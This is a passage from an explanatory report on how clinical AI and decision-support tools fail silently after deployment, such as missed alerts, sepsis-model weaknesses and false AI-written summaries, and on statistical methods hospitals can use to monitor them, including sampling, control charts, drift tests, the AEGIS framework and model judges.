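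The thyroid fault was hard to see even in the total number of reminders. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect in its first year. After that, the total declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones, with no sudden drop.

The lead fault shows how hard it can be to reconstruct a failure afterwards. Staff were supposed to document every rule change, but the change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic audit log unreliable. The researchers found the cause by restoring old backup tapes. They also found that users often knew about malfunctions, while the patient safety and quality leaders who might have acted on them mostly did not.

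One hospital with home-built software can't represent all hospitals, but others report similar problems. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, 27 of whom said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine more cases, all involving the codes for how a patient takes a drug. Some of those faults produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared.

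Wrong data can be harder to detect than missing data because the system appears to be working. An interviewee from one institution's IT department told Owens and colleagues about a laboratory fault that a researcher noticed only after six months. The account is anecdotal, since the interviewee gave no date, cause or number of affected results. But any model that read those results would have calculated its scores from them without an error message.

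Replacing the record software can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a study of intensive-care data in which accuracy in predicting deaths dropped suddenly in 2008, when the health record system changed.

### Vendor updates

Vendors can change the model, sometimes without telling the hospital. Direct evidence about unannounced updates is scarce, partly because hospitals can't study updates they don't know about. The upgrade at Brigham and Women's is a useful comparison, even though the hospital knew about it and considered it low-risk. The developers had changed a piece of code to make it easier to maintain and did not intend to alter the reminders.

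An update to a scribe could do much less obvious damage than a flood of absurd reminders. For example, the new version might write shorter notes, which clinicians might welcome, but more often leave out a symptom the patient denied having. A few changed outputs wouldn't prove that the vendor had updated anything, because a language model's outputs can vary without an update. Sandy Aronson, a technology executive at Mass General Brigham, told KFF Health News that an application for genetic counsellors gave different results when his team repeated the same question within a short period.

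An update to a risk model can change what a given score means. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. A hospital that kept its old threshold after an update, or copied another hospital's, could therefore miss far more cases than it intended.

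### A model that was weak from the start

Errors can also accumulate from the day a system goes live, even if neither the software nor the patients change. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues), the University of Michigan study mentioned earlier, was published in June 2021. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's information sheet gave a figure of at least 0.76, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

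According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Epic also said that Michigan's alert threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to assess more patients. Tuning might well have improved the results. The threshold argument is weaker, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold.

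The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that its definition relied on billing codes. Each figure may therefore be correct under its own definition. The Michigan figure is more relevant to clinicians, who need a warning when the patient becomes ill rather than a prediction of later billing codes, but it describes only one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

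Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients, and all four sites in the 2026 validation did so. Across 227,091 patient encounters, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. False alarms were still common. At thresholds that detected 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. The validation also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites.

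Wong and colleagues report Epic figures showing that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Some may have tested it locally and found it adequate, but at any hospital where it performs as it did at Michigan, the errors have continued for years after researchers published the problem. The last term in the formula should therefore count the time until someone corrects the fault. At Brigham and Women's, too, users reported the false anti-clotting alerts almost at once, but the teams took 19 days to find and fix the cause.

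### Wrong text that spreads through the record

An error in a note can outlast the fault that caused it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, July 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. His medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that suggests codes and summaries for documents arriving at GP practices. The summary named the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention it and instead reported chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses.

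The man had a routine blood test the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his record together and found the AI summaries. An NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error. A member of staff had spotted the mistakes and begun to correct the summary, but was distracted and saved the original version. Nolan's account doesn't give the exact date of the entry, so it is unclear how long the false diagnosis had been in the record. It also doesn't mention a check of the practice's other summaries, which would be needed to show that the error was a one-off.

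Case review succeeded in this example because a person noticed the error, but the error still entered the record and presumably led to the screening invitation. Once another system has acted on a diagnosis, correcting the original summary may not cancel the letters, codes or appointments that resulted.

Repetition can also make a false statement more believable. Suppose a scribe wrongly records diabetes, the clinician signs the note, and two later letters repeat the diagnosis. The next doctor sees the diagnosis in three documents, which look like independent evidence but all trace back to the scribe's error. The accumulation formula counts this as one error, although three documents are wrong.

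Healthwatch England has collected errors that could spread in this way, some of which Stanciuc recounts. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told that the damage was present. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Patients are often the ones who notice such errors, but omissions are harder for them to spot. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient who used Anima's triage system reports that the GP several times seemed not to have seen information the patient had entered.

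AI systems increasingly read the record as well as write in it. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes a tool at Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals that extracts diagnoses and test results from records to help write discharge letters. The NHS plans to introduce it nationally. If an AI scribe had put a false diagnosis in the record, the tool could copy it into a letter to the GP, and a reviewer who compared the letter with the record would find no error. The second version of Epic's sepsis model also uses past diagnoses as inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. None of these sources documents an error that passed from one AI system to another, but in most hospitals no one could trace such an error.

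### Errors concentrated in small groups

Some errors affect only a small group of patients, and each clinician sees too few of these errors to recognise a pattern. For example, 50 of the hospital's 5,000 weekly notes might concern patients with an accent the scribe handles badly. If 20% of those drafts contained a serious error, compared with 1% of the others, the group would have ten such drafts a week. If these were spread evenly over 250 clinicians, each clinician would see one about every 25 weeks. The hospital's overall error rate would be 1.19% instead of 1%, a difference that could easily be mistaken for chance, while patients in the group faced 20 times the usual risk.

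The same applies to image-reading tools and risk scores. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues about a model that worked well for one group of patients but not for others, and said that even a different scanner could affect results. A legal expert in the same study worried that a model that works at a large academic centre might fail at a small clinic in southern Idaho without anyone noticing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A missed infection is often most dangerous for these patients.

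Owens and colleagues also describe a widely used algorithm that predicted health costs as a stand-in for medical need. It cut the number of Black patients who qualified for extra services by more than half. Discovering this required comparing the scores of many Black and white patients with how ill they were.

### Growing trust after quiet periods

Clinicians may miss a larger share of errors after a long quiet period because of vigilance decrement. In the example of 5,000 notes, suppose clinicians come to trust the scribe and catch 40% of serious errors instead of 60%. Thirty wrong notes a week then get through instead of 20, although the software hasn't changed. If an update doubles the error rate, 60 get through. Clinicians who notice fewer errors also report fewer, so the hospital will probably take longer to detect the increase.

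Evidence that trust grows this way over months of routine use is mostly indirect. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, include clinicians' overreliance among the risks that may emerge gradually. They argue that reporting systems designed for separate incidents are poorly suited to slow deterioration, because there may be no single event to report. Their article is a viewpoint and measures neither overreliance nor slow deterioration, but the thyroid alert fits the argument because it did not stop for everyone on the same day.

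Clinicians may stop trusting a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes a clinician who has learned to treat a sepsis model's alerts as background noise. Such a clinician may also dismiss correct alerts, and may keep doing so after the hospital improves the model, so the harm from the poor version can continue.

### Documented error and documented harm

These cases contain good evidence of error but much less evidence of harm to patients:

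| Case | Recorded effect on patients | Evidence needed to show further harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing thyroid and lead alerts | None; the researchers counted alerts | Patients who missed a test because of the fault and became ill as a result |
| First Epic sepsis model | None that the 2021 study attributed to the model | Patients whose treatment was late because staff relied on the lack of an alert |
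| Pennsylvania cancer model | Hundreds of missed prompts, with likely effects on care in Parikh's view | Patients who would have chosen different treatment after a conversation |
| Veterans Affairs risk score | More veterans wrongly flagged as high-risk | Veterans who lost care because it went to others |
| Laboratory system | None that the interviewee mentioned | Treatment decisions based on the wrong results |
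| London summary | A false diagnosis, a needless invitation and a brief worry | Wrong treatment or a lasting effect on later care |

The 176,708 missing alerts may represent far fewer children, because the lead reminder could appear several times during one visit. Some of their doctors would have ordered the test anyway, and the reminders for one- and three-year-olds still worked. To establish harm, researchers would have to find children who were not tested in time, show that the reminder would have changed this, and show that earlier treatment would have helped.

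The same difficulty applies to sepsis. A patient may die after the model fails to raise an alert, but the clinician might already have recognised the infection, or the patient might have died even with prompt treatment. Comparing patients with and without alerts doesn't show whether the model affected the outcome, because those with alerts are usually sicker. The effect may also appear months later at another hospital. As at Veterans Affairs, an investigator may be unable to tell which notes staff wrote with AI.

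The clearest link between silent failures and patients' care comes from ordinary software and equipment. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* draws on Veterans Affairs investigations into late diagnoses. In one, a laboratory test had no cut-off for an abnormal result, so the clinician was not notified and missed the result. Outdated radiology codes also failed to trigger notifications, and a faulty printer failed to print more than 1,000 letters with test results. The investigators could trace these links because they started with patients whose diagnoses were delayed and worked back to the cause. Someone who starts from a faulty AI system has to search for harm among thousands of patients, most of whom had none.

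Harm can also be too rare to appear in a hospital's overall statistics. If 2% of the 520 extra wrong notes in the earlier example injured a patient, about ten people would be hurt among 130,000 visits over six months. That would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation in admissions and deaths, and each case would probably look like an isolated mistake by the clinician who signed the note. An NHS worker who spoke to Nolan pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never know that anything was wrong, so they couldn't report it.

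## Reviewing outputs by sampling and statistics

Errors are much more common than the injuries they cause, so a hospital that looks for errors directly can find a fault long before it affects admissions or deaths. Reviewing a few hundred notes rather than every note can be enough if the hospital chooses them well and judges them consistently.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The hospital first has to define a reportable error. For an AI scribe, it could be any statement or omission in the draft that might change treatment, follow-up or another clinician's decision if no one corrected it. This would include a wrong dose but not an awkward sentence. The definition greatly affects the measured error rate. Physicians at UC Davis had some concern about roughly a third of their drafts but found a serious error in only 5.3%.

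The sample should come from the list of visits or scans, because a list of AI outputs leaves out patients for whom the system produced nothing. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British departments, gives an illustrative case. An emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but the tool isn't approved for children. A radiographer sees bleeding inside a child's skull and assumes the AI will flag it, so the child waits several hours for a report. An audit of the AI's outputs could easily miss that scan.

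In a random sample, every visit has the same chance of selection, so reviewers can estimate the overall error rate. They should draw the sample every week, before the vendor deletes the transcripts, and spread it across all the clinicians. However, a random sample reveals little about small groups. In the earlier example of patients with an accent that the scribe handles badly, a random sample of 100 notes would include only one from that group on average. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital, device generation or patient group. The hospital can therefore draw a second sample from the notes it is most concerned about, such as those with new drugs or those from the first days after an update.

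Reviewers can't estimate the overall error rate by adding the two samples together. Suppose they read 20 notes from the accent group and 80 from other patients. At the error rates in the earlier example, 20% and 1%, they would expect 4.8 errors in the 100 notes, a rate of 4.8%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of visits gives the true rate of 1.19%.

People reviewing an AI scribe's notes will know they are reading AI drafts, but the hospital can hide the software version, the date, the clinician's name and the clinician's edits from them. Reviewers who know an update arrived on Monday may look harder for errors in Tuesday's notes. Mixing in notes from before the update reduces this problem and also shows whether reviewers have become stricter over time.

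Two reviewers should read some of the same notes independently, so that the hospital can measure their agreement. The plain percentage is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each reviewer flags five of 100 notes, and three of those are the same notes. They agree on 96 notes, but since both consider most notes sound, chance alone would make them agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

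kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.58 is only moderate. The reviewers disagreed about four of the seven notes that at least one of them flagged.

A third reviewer can settle such disagreements, which matters because even a few reviewer mistakes can distort the measured error rate when errors are rare. If 1% of notes contain a serious error and reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of the sound notes, they will report a rate of about 2%, double the true rate.

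The hospital should also choose a threshold and a response before anyone reads the notes, since people may be tempted to explain away an unwelcome result. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each department. In its example, the rate at which AI and radiologists disagree about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department then reviews the affected cases and monitors all collapsed-lung detections more closely until it understands the cause. A department could also respond by reading more cases or suspending the tool.

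The illustration gives no sample size, but the conclusion depends on it. If the department knows from long experience that 3% is normal, about 100 cases would usually be enough to detect a rise to 8%. If the 3% comes from a single earlier audit, the earlier audit and the new one each need about 260 cases, because the 3% is uncertain too.

### How many outputs to read

If *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of outputs in the sample, then:

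chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction *p* of outputs contain errors, the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance.

By the same formula, when reviewers find no errors in *n* outputs, the upper 95% bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If a week's review of 100 notes finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Reviewers would need to check about 300 notes without finding an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

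It takes more outputs to show that the error rate has risen, because some errors are normal. The usual calculation accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the higher one, the required number is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the answer is about 790 notes. Reviewers would expect about eight errors in that many notes at the normal rate, and the hospital would raise the alarm at 13. Smaller rises take far longer to detect:

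| Rise in the error rate | Notes needed | Time at 100 notes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | About 2,830 | 28 weeks |
| 1% to 2% | About 790 | 8 weeks |
| 1% to 3% | About 240 | 2 to 3 weeks |

Reviewing 100 notes a week at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, and having a second person read 20 of them adds almost two more. Five minutes is unrealistic unless the reviewer works from the transcript and listens to the recording only when something seems doubtful. A language model could do some of this reading, but the hospital would then have to check the model too.

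In the earlier example, the update lets through 20 extra wrong notes each week, so the total is 160 after eight weeks, compared with 520 after 26. The eight-week sample has a one-in-five chance of missing the change, but if the next one detects it, the total is still only 320. A 26-week delay is realistic for hospitals that check rarely. Chow and colleagues cite a statement in which several international radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring but accept yearly re-evaluation as the minimum. With a yearly check, a fault that begins at a random time goes unchecked for about 26 weeks on average.

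Reviewers can detect a rise in serious errors much sooner in the original drafts than in the signed notes. If clinicians catch 60% of serious errors, a rise from 1% to 2% in the drafts becomes a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% in the signed notes. Detecting the smaller rise takes about 2,000 notes, or 20 weeks. The signed notes matter more to patients, so it is best to read both the draft and the signed note from the same visit.

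The figure of 790 also applies only if the hospital already knows its normal error rate. A hospital that starts sampling only when it suspects an update needs about 1,830 notes from before the change and as many from after it, and the vendor may have deleted the older transcripts. Starting when the system goes live is therefore much less work.

Reviewers need smaller samples to detect changes in more common errors. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% takes only about 150 notes, so reviewers could track minor errors as an early warning of serious ones. This helps only if the two rise together, but an update to the AI could make notes tidier while making the doses in them less reliable.

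### Charts of the weekly count

A fixed sample of 800 notes works best if the update arrives at the start of the eight weeks. If it arrives halfway through, half the notes come from the old version, so the sample understates the rise. Reviewers can reduce this problem by charting the results every week.

A control chart plots each week's result against limits that results would rarely cross by chance, usually three standard deviations from the average. With 100 notes a week and an error rate of 1%, reviewers expect one error a week, and the standard deviation is also about one. The upper limit is therefore just under four, so four or more errors in a week would prompt an investigation. This happens by chance about once in 54 weeks. If the error rate doubles, the chart takes about seven weeks on average to detect it.

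In 2022, Feng and colleagues proposed monitoring clinical AI with statistical process control, a method long used in factories. As Chow and colleagues summarise the proposal, hospitals would track a model's inputs, its target outcomes and the relationship between them. A result outside set limits suggests "special-cause" variation, meaning that something specific has changed, and staff would then look for the cause and correct it. A hospital still needs evidence that its own limits detect real faults without too many false alarms.

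A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that a control chart ignores. Each week, the reviewer takes the previous total, adds the number of errors and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. In this example, the allowance is 1.5, halfway between the normal one error a week and the two that reviewers would expect after a doubling. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 4. Suppose the vendor updates the scribe after week 4:

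| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 notes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

No week has four errors, so the control chart never signals. The CUSUM signals in week 10, six weeks after the update. With these settings, it takes between seven and eight weeks on average to detect a doubling and gives a false alarm about once in 125 weeks. It is therefore about as fast as the control chart, with fewer than half as many false alarms.

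Both charts can also track the number of alerts a system sends, which requires no reviewers. A control chart would quickly show that a sepsis model had stopped sending alerts. A CUSUM that adds up shortfalls would have been well suited to detecting the gradual decline in thyroid reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

A hospital running 20 independent control charts like the one above would get a false alarm about every three weeks by chance alone, and staff could start to ignore the alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends statistical procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false when many tests run at once.

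A control chart can't show that a system was poor from the start. The first Epic sepsis model could have kept missing most cases at the University of Michigan without ever crossing the chart's limits. Someone also has to decide whether the normal rate is acceptable.

### Checks on inputs and outputs alone

Reviewing outputs against a reference standard is slow, so hospitals may prefer to test the model's inputs, which software can do every night. The software compares recent patients with patients from when the model went live and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of each group at or below every value of an input, such as blood pressure, and reports the largest gap.

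Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing a model's input data and testing its performance. A data test checks whether the inputs have changed at all. A performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than the hospital has decided it can tolerate. Only the performance test shows whether the model has become worse, but it requires correct answers for recent patients, which may be late, expensive or unavailable.

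An input check could have revealed the missing blood tests at the University of Pennsylvania, and a daily count of drug codes could have revealed the new code that caused the thyroid fault. Staff could have investigated both problems without waiting for patients' outcomes.

But an input check can flag a harmless change. With 50,000 patients in each period and an ordinary spread of ages, a rise in average age from 61.0 to 61.3 would be statistically significant on a standard test of averages. Few models would perform noticeably differently on patients about four months older. Almost any change is significant in a large enough sample, so the hospital has to decide how large a change matters.

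A change that the check misses is more dangerous. Concept drift after a new treatment, for example, can make a model less accurate even though its inputs look normal. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume a stable relationship between inputs and outcomes, and that hospitals usually can't verify this assumption without testing it directly. The tests can also be weak when a model has many inputs.

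Checks on outputs have similar limits but can detect some faults very quickly. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the AI's recall rate, the share of mammograms it flagged for follow-up, tripled to nearly 50% after a routine upgrade to the mammography software. Staff could see that something was wrong without a reference standard, since far fewer than half of the women screened have breast cancer. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and a new threshold for that software version solved the problem.

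A smaller change would have been harder to interpret. If the recall rate had risen by a tenth, the AI might have been finding more cancers, producing more false alarms, or reading images from a higher-risk group of women. Small changes in the length of scribe notes or the number of drugs they list are also hard to interpret.

Dolin and colleagues propose using tests on the input data to decide when to test performance, then identifying the patients most affected so that the hospital can collect correct answers for them. This would use reviewers' time efficiently. But a hospital that reviewed outputs only after an input alarm could miss faults that leave the inputs unchanged, so it should also keep reviewing a small random sample. Their position paper covers only predictive models. It describes the approach and its open problems, but does not report on a hospital that has used it in routine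 care.

### Outcomes that arrive late or change because of the alert

The Pennsylvania model predicts death within 180 days, so the hospital can't fully judge a score from January until July. Judging it earlier can be misleading. Suppose 10% of patients die within 180 days, but only 4% die within the first 60. A reviewer who compares the predicted 10% with the deaths in the first 60 days will conclude that an accurate model overstates the risk. A fair comparison uses the same follow-up time for every patient, for example by comparing this year's 60-day deaths with last year's among patients with similar scores. This provides a warning four months sooner, but only about deaths in the first 60 days.

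Alerts are harder to evaluate when they lead staff to prevent the predicted event. Suppose a sepsis model first runs in shadow mode, where staff can't see its alerts, and 40 of every 100 flagged patients develop sepsis. After go-live, staff treat flagged patients early and prevent half of these cases. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model is as accurate as before and patients are better off. If the vendor retrained the model on the new data, the model could rate these patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

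The shadow period provides a baseline without this problem, but the baseline becomes less useful as patients and treatments change. Hiding a random selection of alerts after go-live and comparing what happens to the patients would give the clearest answer, but this is hard to justify if the hospital believes the alerts save lives. Randomly assigning wards to one of two thresholds or versions is easier to defend when the hospital doesn't know which is better.

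Reviewers can also judge the alert by the patient's condition when the alert appeared. A clinician who can't see the score or the later outcome reads the chart up to that moment and decides whether the patient needed urgent assessment. This avoids the effect of later treatment, but it relies on judgement, so the hospital again has to measure how well reviewers agree.

Missed cases, in which a patient develops sepsis without an alert, are somewhat easier to count because no alert prompted treatment that could have prevented the sepsis. The count may still be affected if staff see low scores and take less care with those patients.

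### Comparing AI results with radiology reports

Radiologists write a report on almost every scan, so their departments already have an expert's answer to compare with the AI's result. However, Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not checking the AI's accuracy against the radiologist's diagnosis.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for AI that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest x-rays. The department audits the tool first in shadow mode and again after go-live. In a simple audit, staff review every x-ray that the AI flagged and calculate how many flags were correct. This takes little time but can't find cases that the AI missed. A fuller audit uses software to search all the reports for mentions of a collapsed lung, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax". When the AI and the report disagree, an expert radiologist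 decides which was correct.

An invented example shows what the fuller audit can and can't find. Of 1,000 x-rays, 50 show a collapsed lung. In shadow mode, the results are as follows:

| Who found it | Shadow mode | After go-live |
|---|---|---|
| AI and radiologist | 38 | 38 |
| AI only | 2 | 2 |
| Radiologist only | 7 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 8 |
| Cases that the audit can confirm | 47 | 42 |
| AI's apparent sensitivity | 40 of 47 (85%) | 40 of 42 (95%) |

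The AI's real sensitivity, the share of all cases that it found, is 40 of 50, or 80%. In shadow mode the audit gives 40 of 47, or 85%, because no one reviews the x-rays of the three cases that both the AI and the radiologist considered normal. The shadow audit also gives what the college calls the enhanced detection rate, the share of confirmed cases that the AI found and the radiologist missed, which here is 2 of 47, or about 4%.

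The second column shows what could happen if radiologists came to trust the AI's normal results. They find only two of the ten cases the AI misses, instead of seven. The AI hasn't changed, but its apparent sensitivity rises from 85% to 95%, and its disagreements with radiologists fall from nine to four. The department could easily take this for an improvement, although patients are worse off.

The college advises that a department looking only for change over time may not need an expert to establish the right answer in every case, as long as it uses the same method consistently. This saves a lot of work and is otherwise sensible, but it requires radiologists to keep reading in the same way, which automation bias may make unlikely.

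The remedy is to have a radiologist who can't see the AI's result or the first report reread some scans, including ones on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed. The department needs a fairly large sample. After go-live, eight of the 958 x-rays that both considered normal show a collapsed lung, and a random 50 of those x-rays would contain none of the eight about two-thirds of the time. Where possible, the college prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard. A biopsy result doesn't depend on whether the radiologist trusted the AI, but doctors usually take biopsies only when someone already suspects a problem.

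The search software adds errors when it misreads a report's wording. Some AI results also have no obvious equivalent in a report. The international radiology statement that Chow and colleagues cite mentions AI that measures things people can't easily measure.

### The AEGIS framework

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden that turns monitoring results into fixed decisions. The framework is designed mainly for manufacturers that regularly retrain their models. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October.

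AEGIS evaluates each new version of a model separately from the current version. It tests the new version on a "golden" set of patients whose data are never used for training, then approves it, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It tests the current version on the latest batch of patients and raises an alarm if performance falls below a minimum or drops too far below its earlier level, or if the inputs have changed drastically. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version while raising an alarm about the current one.

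In the preprint, Afdideh and colleagues tested the framework on a sepsis model with records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from a public research competition. They kept 4,067 patients as the golden set. The drift score is the share of 34 inputs that changed significantly on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

| Data added | Drift score | Sensitivity on the golden set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, then five ordinary batches | 0 | 72.3% to 75.3% | Approved each time |
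| A batch with half its patients from a second hospital | 0.41 | 80.9% | Approved with extra monitoring |
| 3,000 ordinary patients | 0 | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 100 patients with extremely distorted values | 1.00 | 69.7% | Approved, with an alarm about the current model |
| 3,000 ordinary patients | 0.03 | 82.4% | Approved |
| 25,000 patients with many false labels and heavy noise | 1.00 | 42.8% | Rejected, with an alarm about the current model |

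The test shows that the software can reach every possible decision. It is much weaker evidence that AEGIS would detect drift in a hospital, because the researchers designed the later batches to trigger particular results. Real changes are rarely as obvious as the distortions in the fourth and sixth rows. Input checks can also miss a fall in sensitivity, as in the third row, where the drift score was zero and only testing on the golden set, which has known answers, revealed the fall.

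Some decisions also seem inconsistent with the stated rules. The version with 70.2% sensitivity went to clinical review because it was more than 1.5 percentage points below the first model's 72.3%. The next version had an even lower sensitivity, 69.7%, yet the preprint lists it as approved. The drift ranges also leave a gap. Under the sepsis rules, a score from 0.30 to 0.70 leads to extra monitoring and a score above 0.90 raises an alarm, but a score of 0.80 does neither.

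The margins are small for the amount of data. If sepsis was as common in the golden set as in the first training set (8.8%), there were about 360 sepsis cases, and a fall of 2.1 percentage points in sensitivity would be about eight patients. The preprint recommends confidence intervals when a sample has fewer than about 500 patients, but the precision of sensitivity depends on the number of patients with sepsis, not the total. The model also used data from each patient's whole stay, so the test doesn't show how it would perform as an early warning.

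The second test used real differences between brain scans. Afdideh and colleagues trained a model to outline tumours on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added scans from before surgery to the training data. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the experts' outline to 1 for a perfect match. The score on the golden set of 200 patients scanned after treatment peaked at 0.742, then fell to about 0.70 as they added more scans from before surgery. AEGIS rejected all five later versions. One of them scored 0.931 on the newest batch but only 0.707 on the golden set, so a developer who looked only at recent patients would have missed the decline.

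However, if a hospital actually switched to scanning patients mostly before surgery, a golden set of scans taken after treatment would no longer represent its patients, and AEGIS might reject the version that suited them best. Someone has to decide when to replace the golden set, and replacing it makes comparisons with earlier versions harder.

Both tests used existing research data, and the preprint describes them as a proof of concept without clinical evaluation. The tests therefore avoided a problem that would arise in live use, where an alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event. If an alert helped a patient avoid sepsis, AEGIS would add that patient to the training data as a patient without sepsis. Expert review of the labels wouldn't correct this, because the patient didn't develop sepsis. The preprint also didn't measure how much staff time the framework needs.

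Hospitals usually can't retrain a vendor's model. The Greek news site Newsbeast quotes Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers, as saying that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval. A hospital could still use the part of AEGIS that monitors the current model. To judge the model's performance, however, it would need reliable outcomes for its most recent patients, and those outcomes are often the last data to arrive.

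## Using other models to review outputs

If a hospital reviews 100 of the 5,000 scribe notes it produces each week, 4,900 go unread. A model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, could read them all. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, which is more than clinicians could review. But the judge also makes mistakes, so a hospital needs to know which errors the judge misses before relying on its grades.

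### How a model judge works

The judge receives the output, the source record and a rubric (a written set of criteria). For a scribe note, the source is the transcript, and one criterion might be that every dose in the note matches it. The judge returns a grade or a flag for each criterion, usually with a reason. The hospital can add up the grades to see how the scribe is performing, or send the flagged notes to a reviewer. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) prefer a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. Their framework, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, was written mostly by Google employees. An ordinary program can do some checks without a judge, such as verifying the arithmetic of a dose.

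The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewing model's instructions are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used a language model to search the 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each one, with a third to settle ties, and 31.3% of the notes still had at least one confirmed error. When the team replaced only the strict instruction with a lenient one for 1,295 of the possible errors, the share that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

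A hospital that rewords its judge's instructions could therefore see the measured error rate jump even though the scribe hasn't changed. Neither instruction is obviously right. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors confirmed under the strict standard, but also thought all nine of the rejected errors in the sample were genuine.

### Calibration against clinicians' labels

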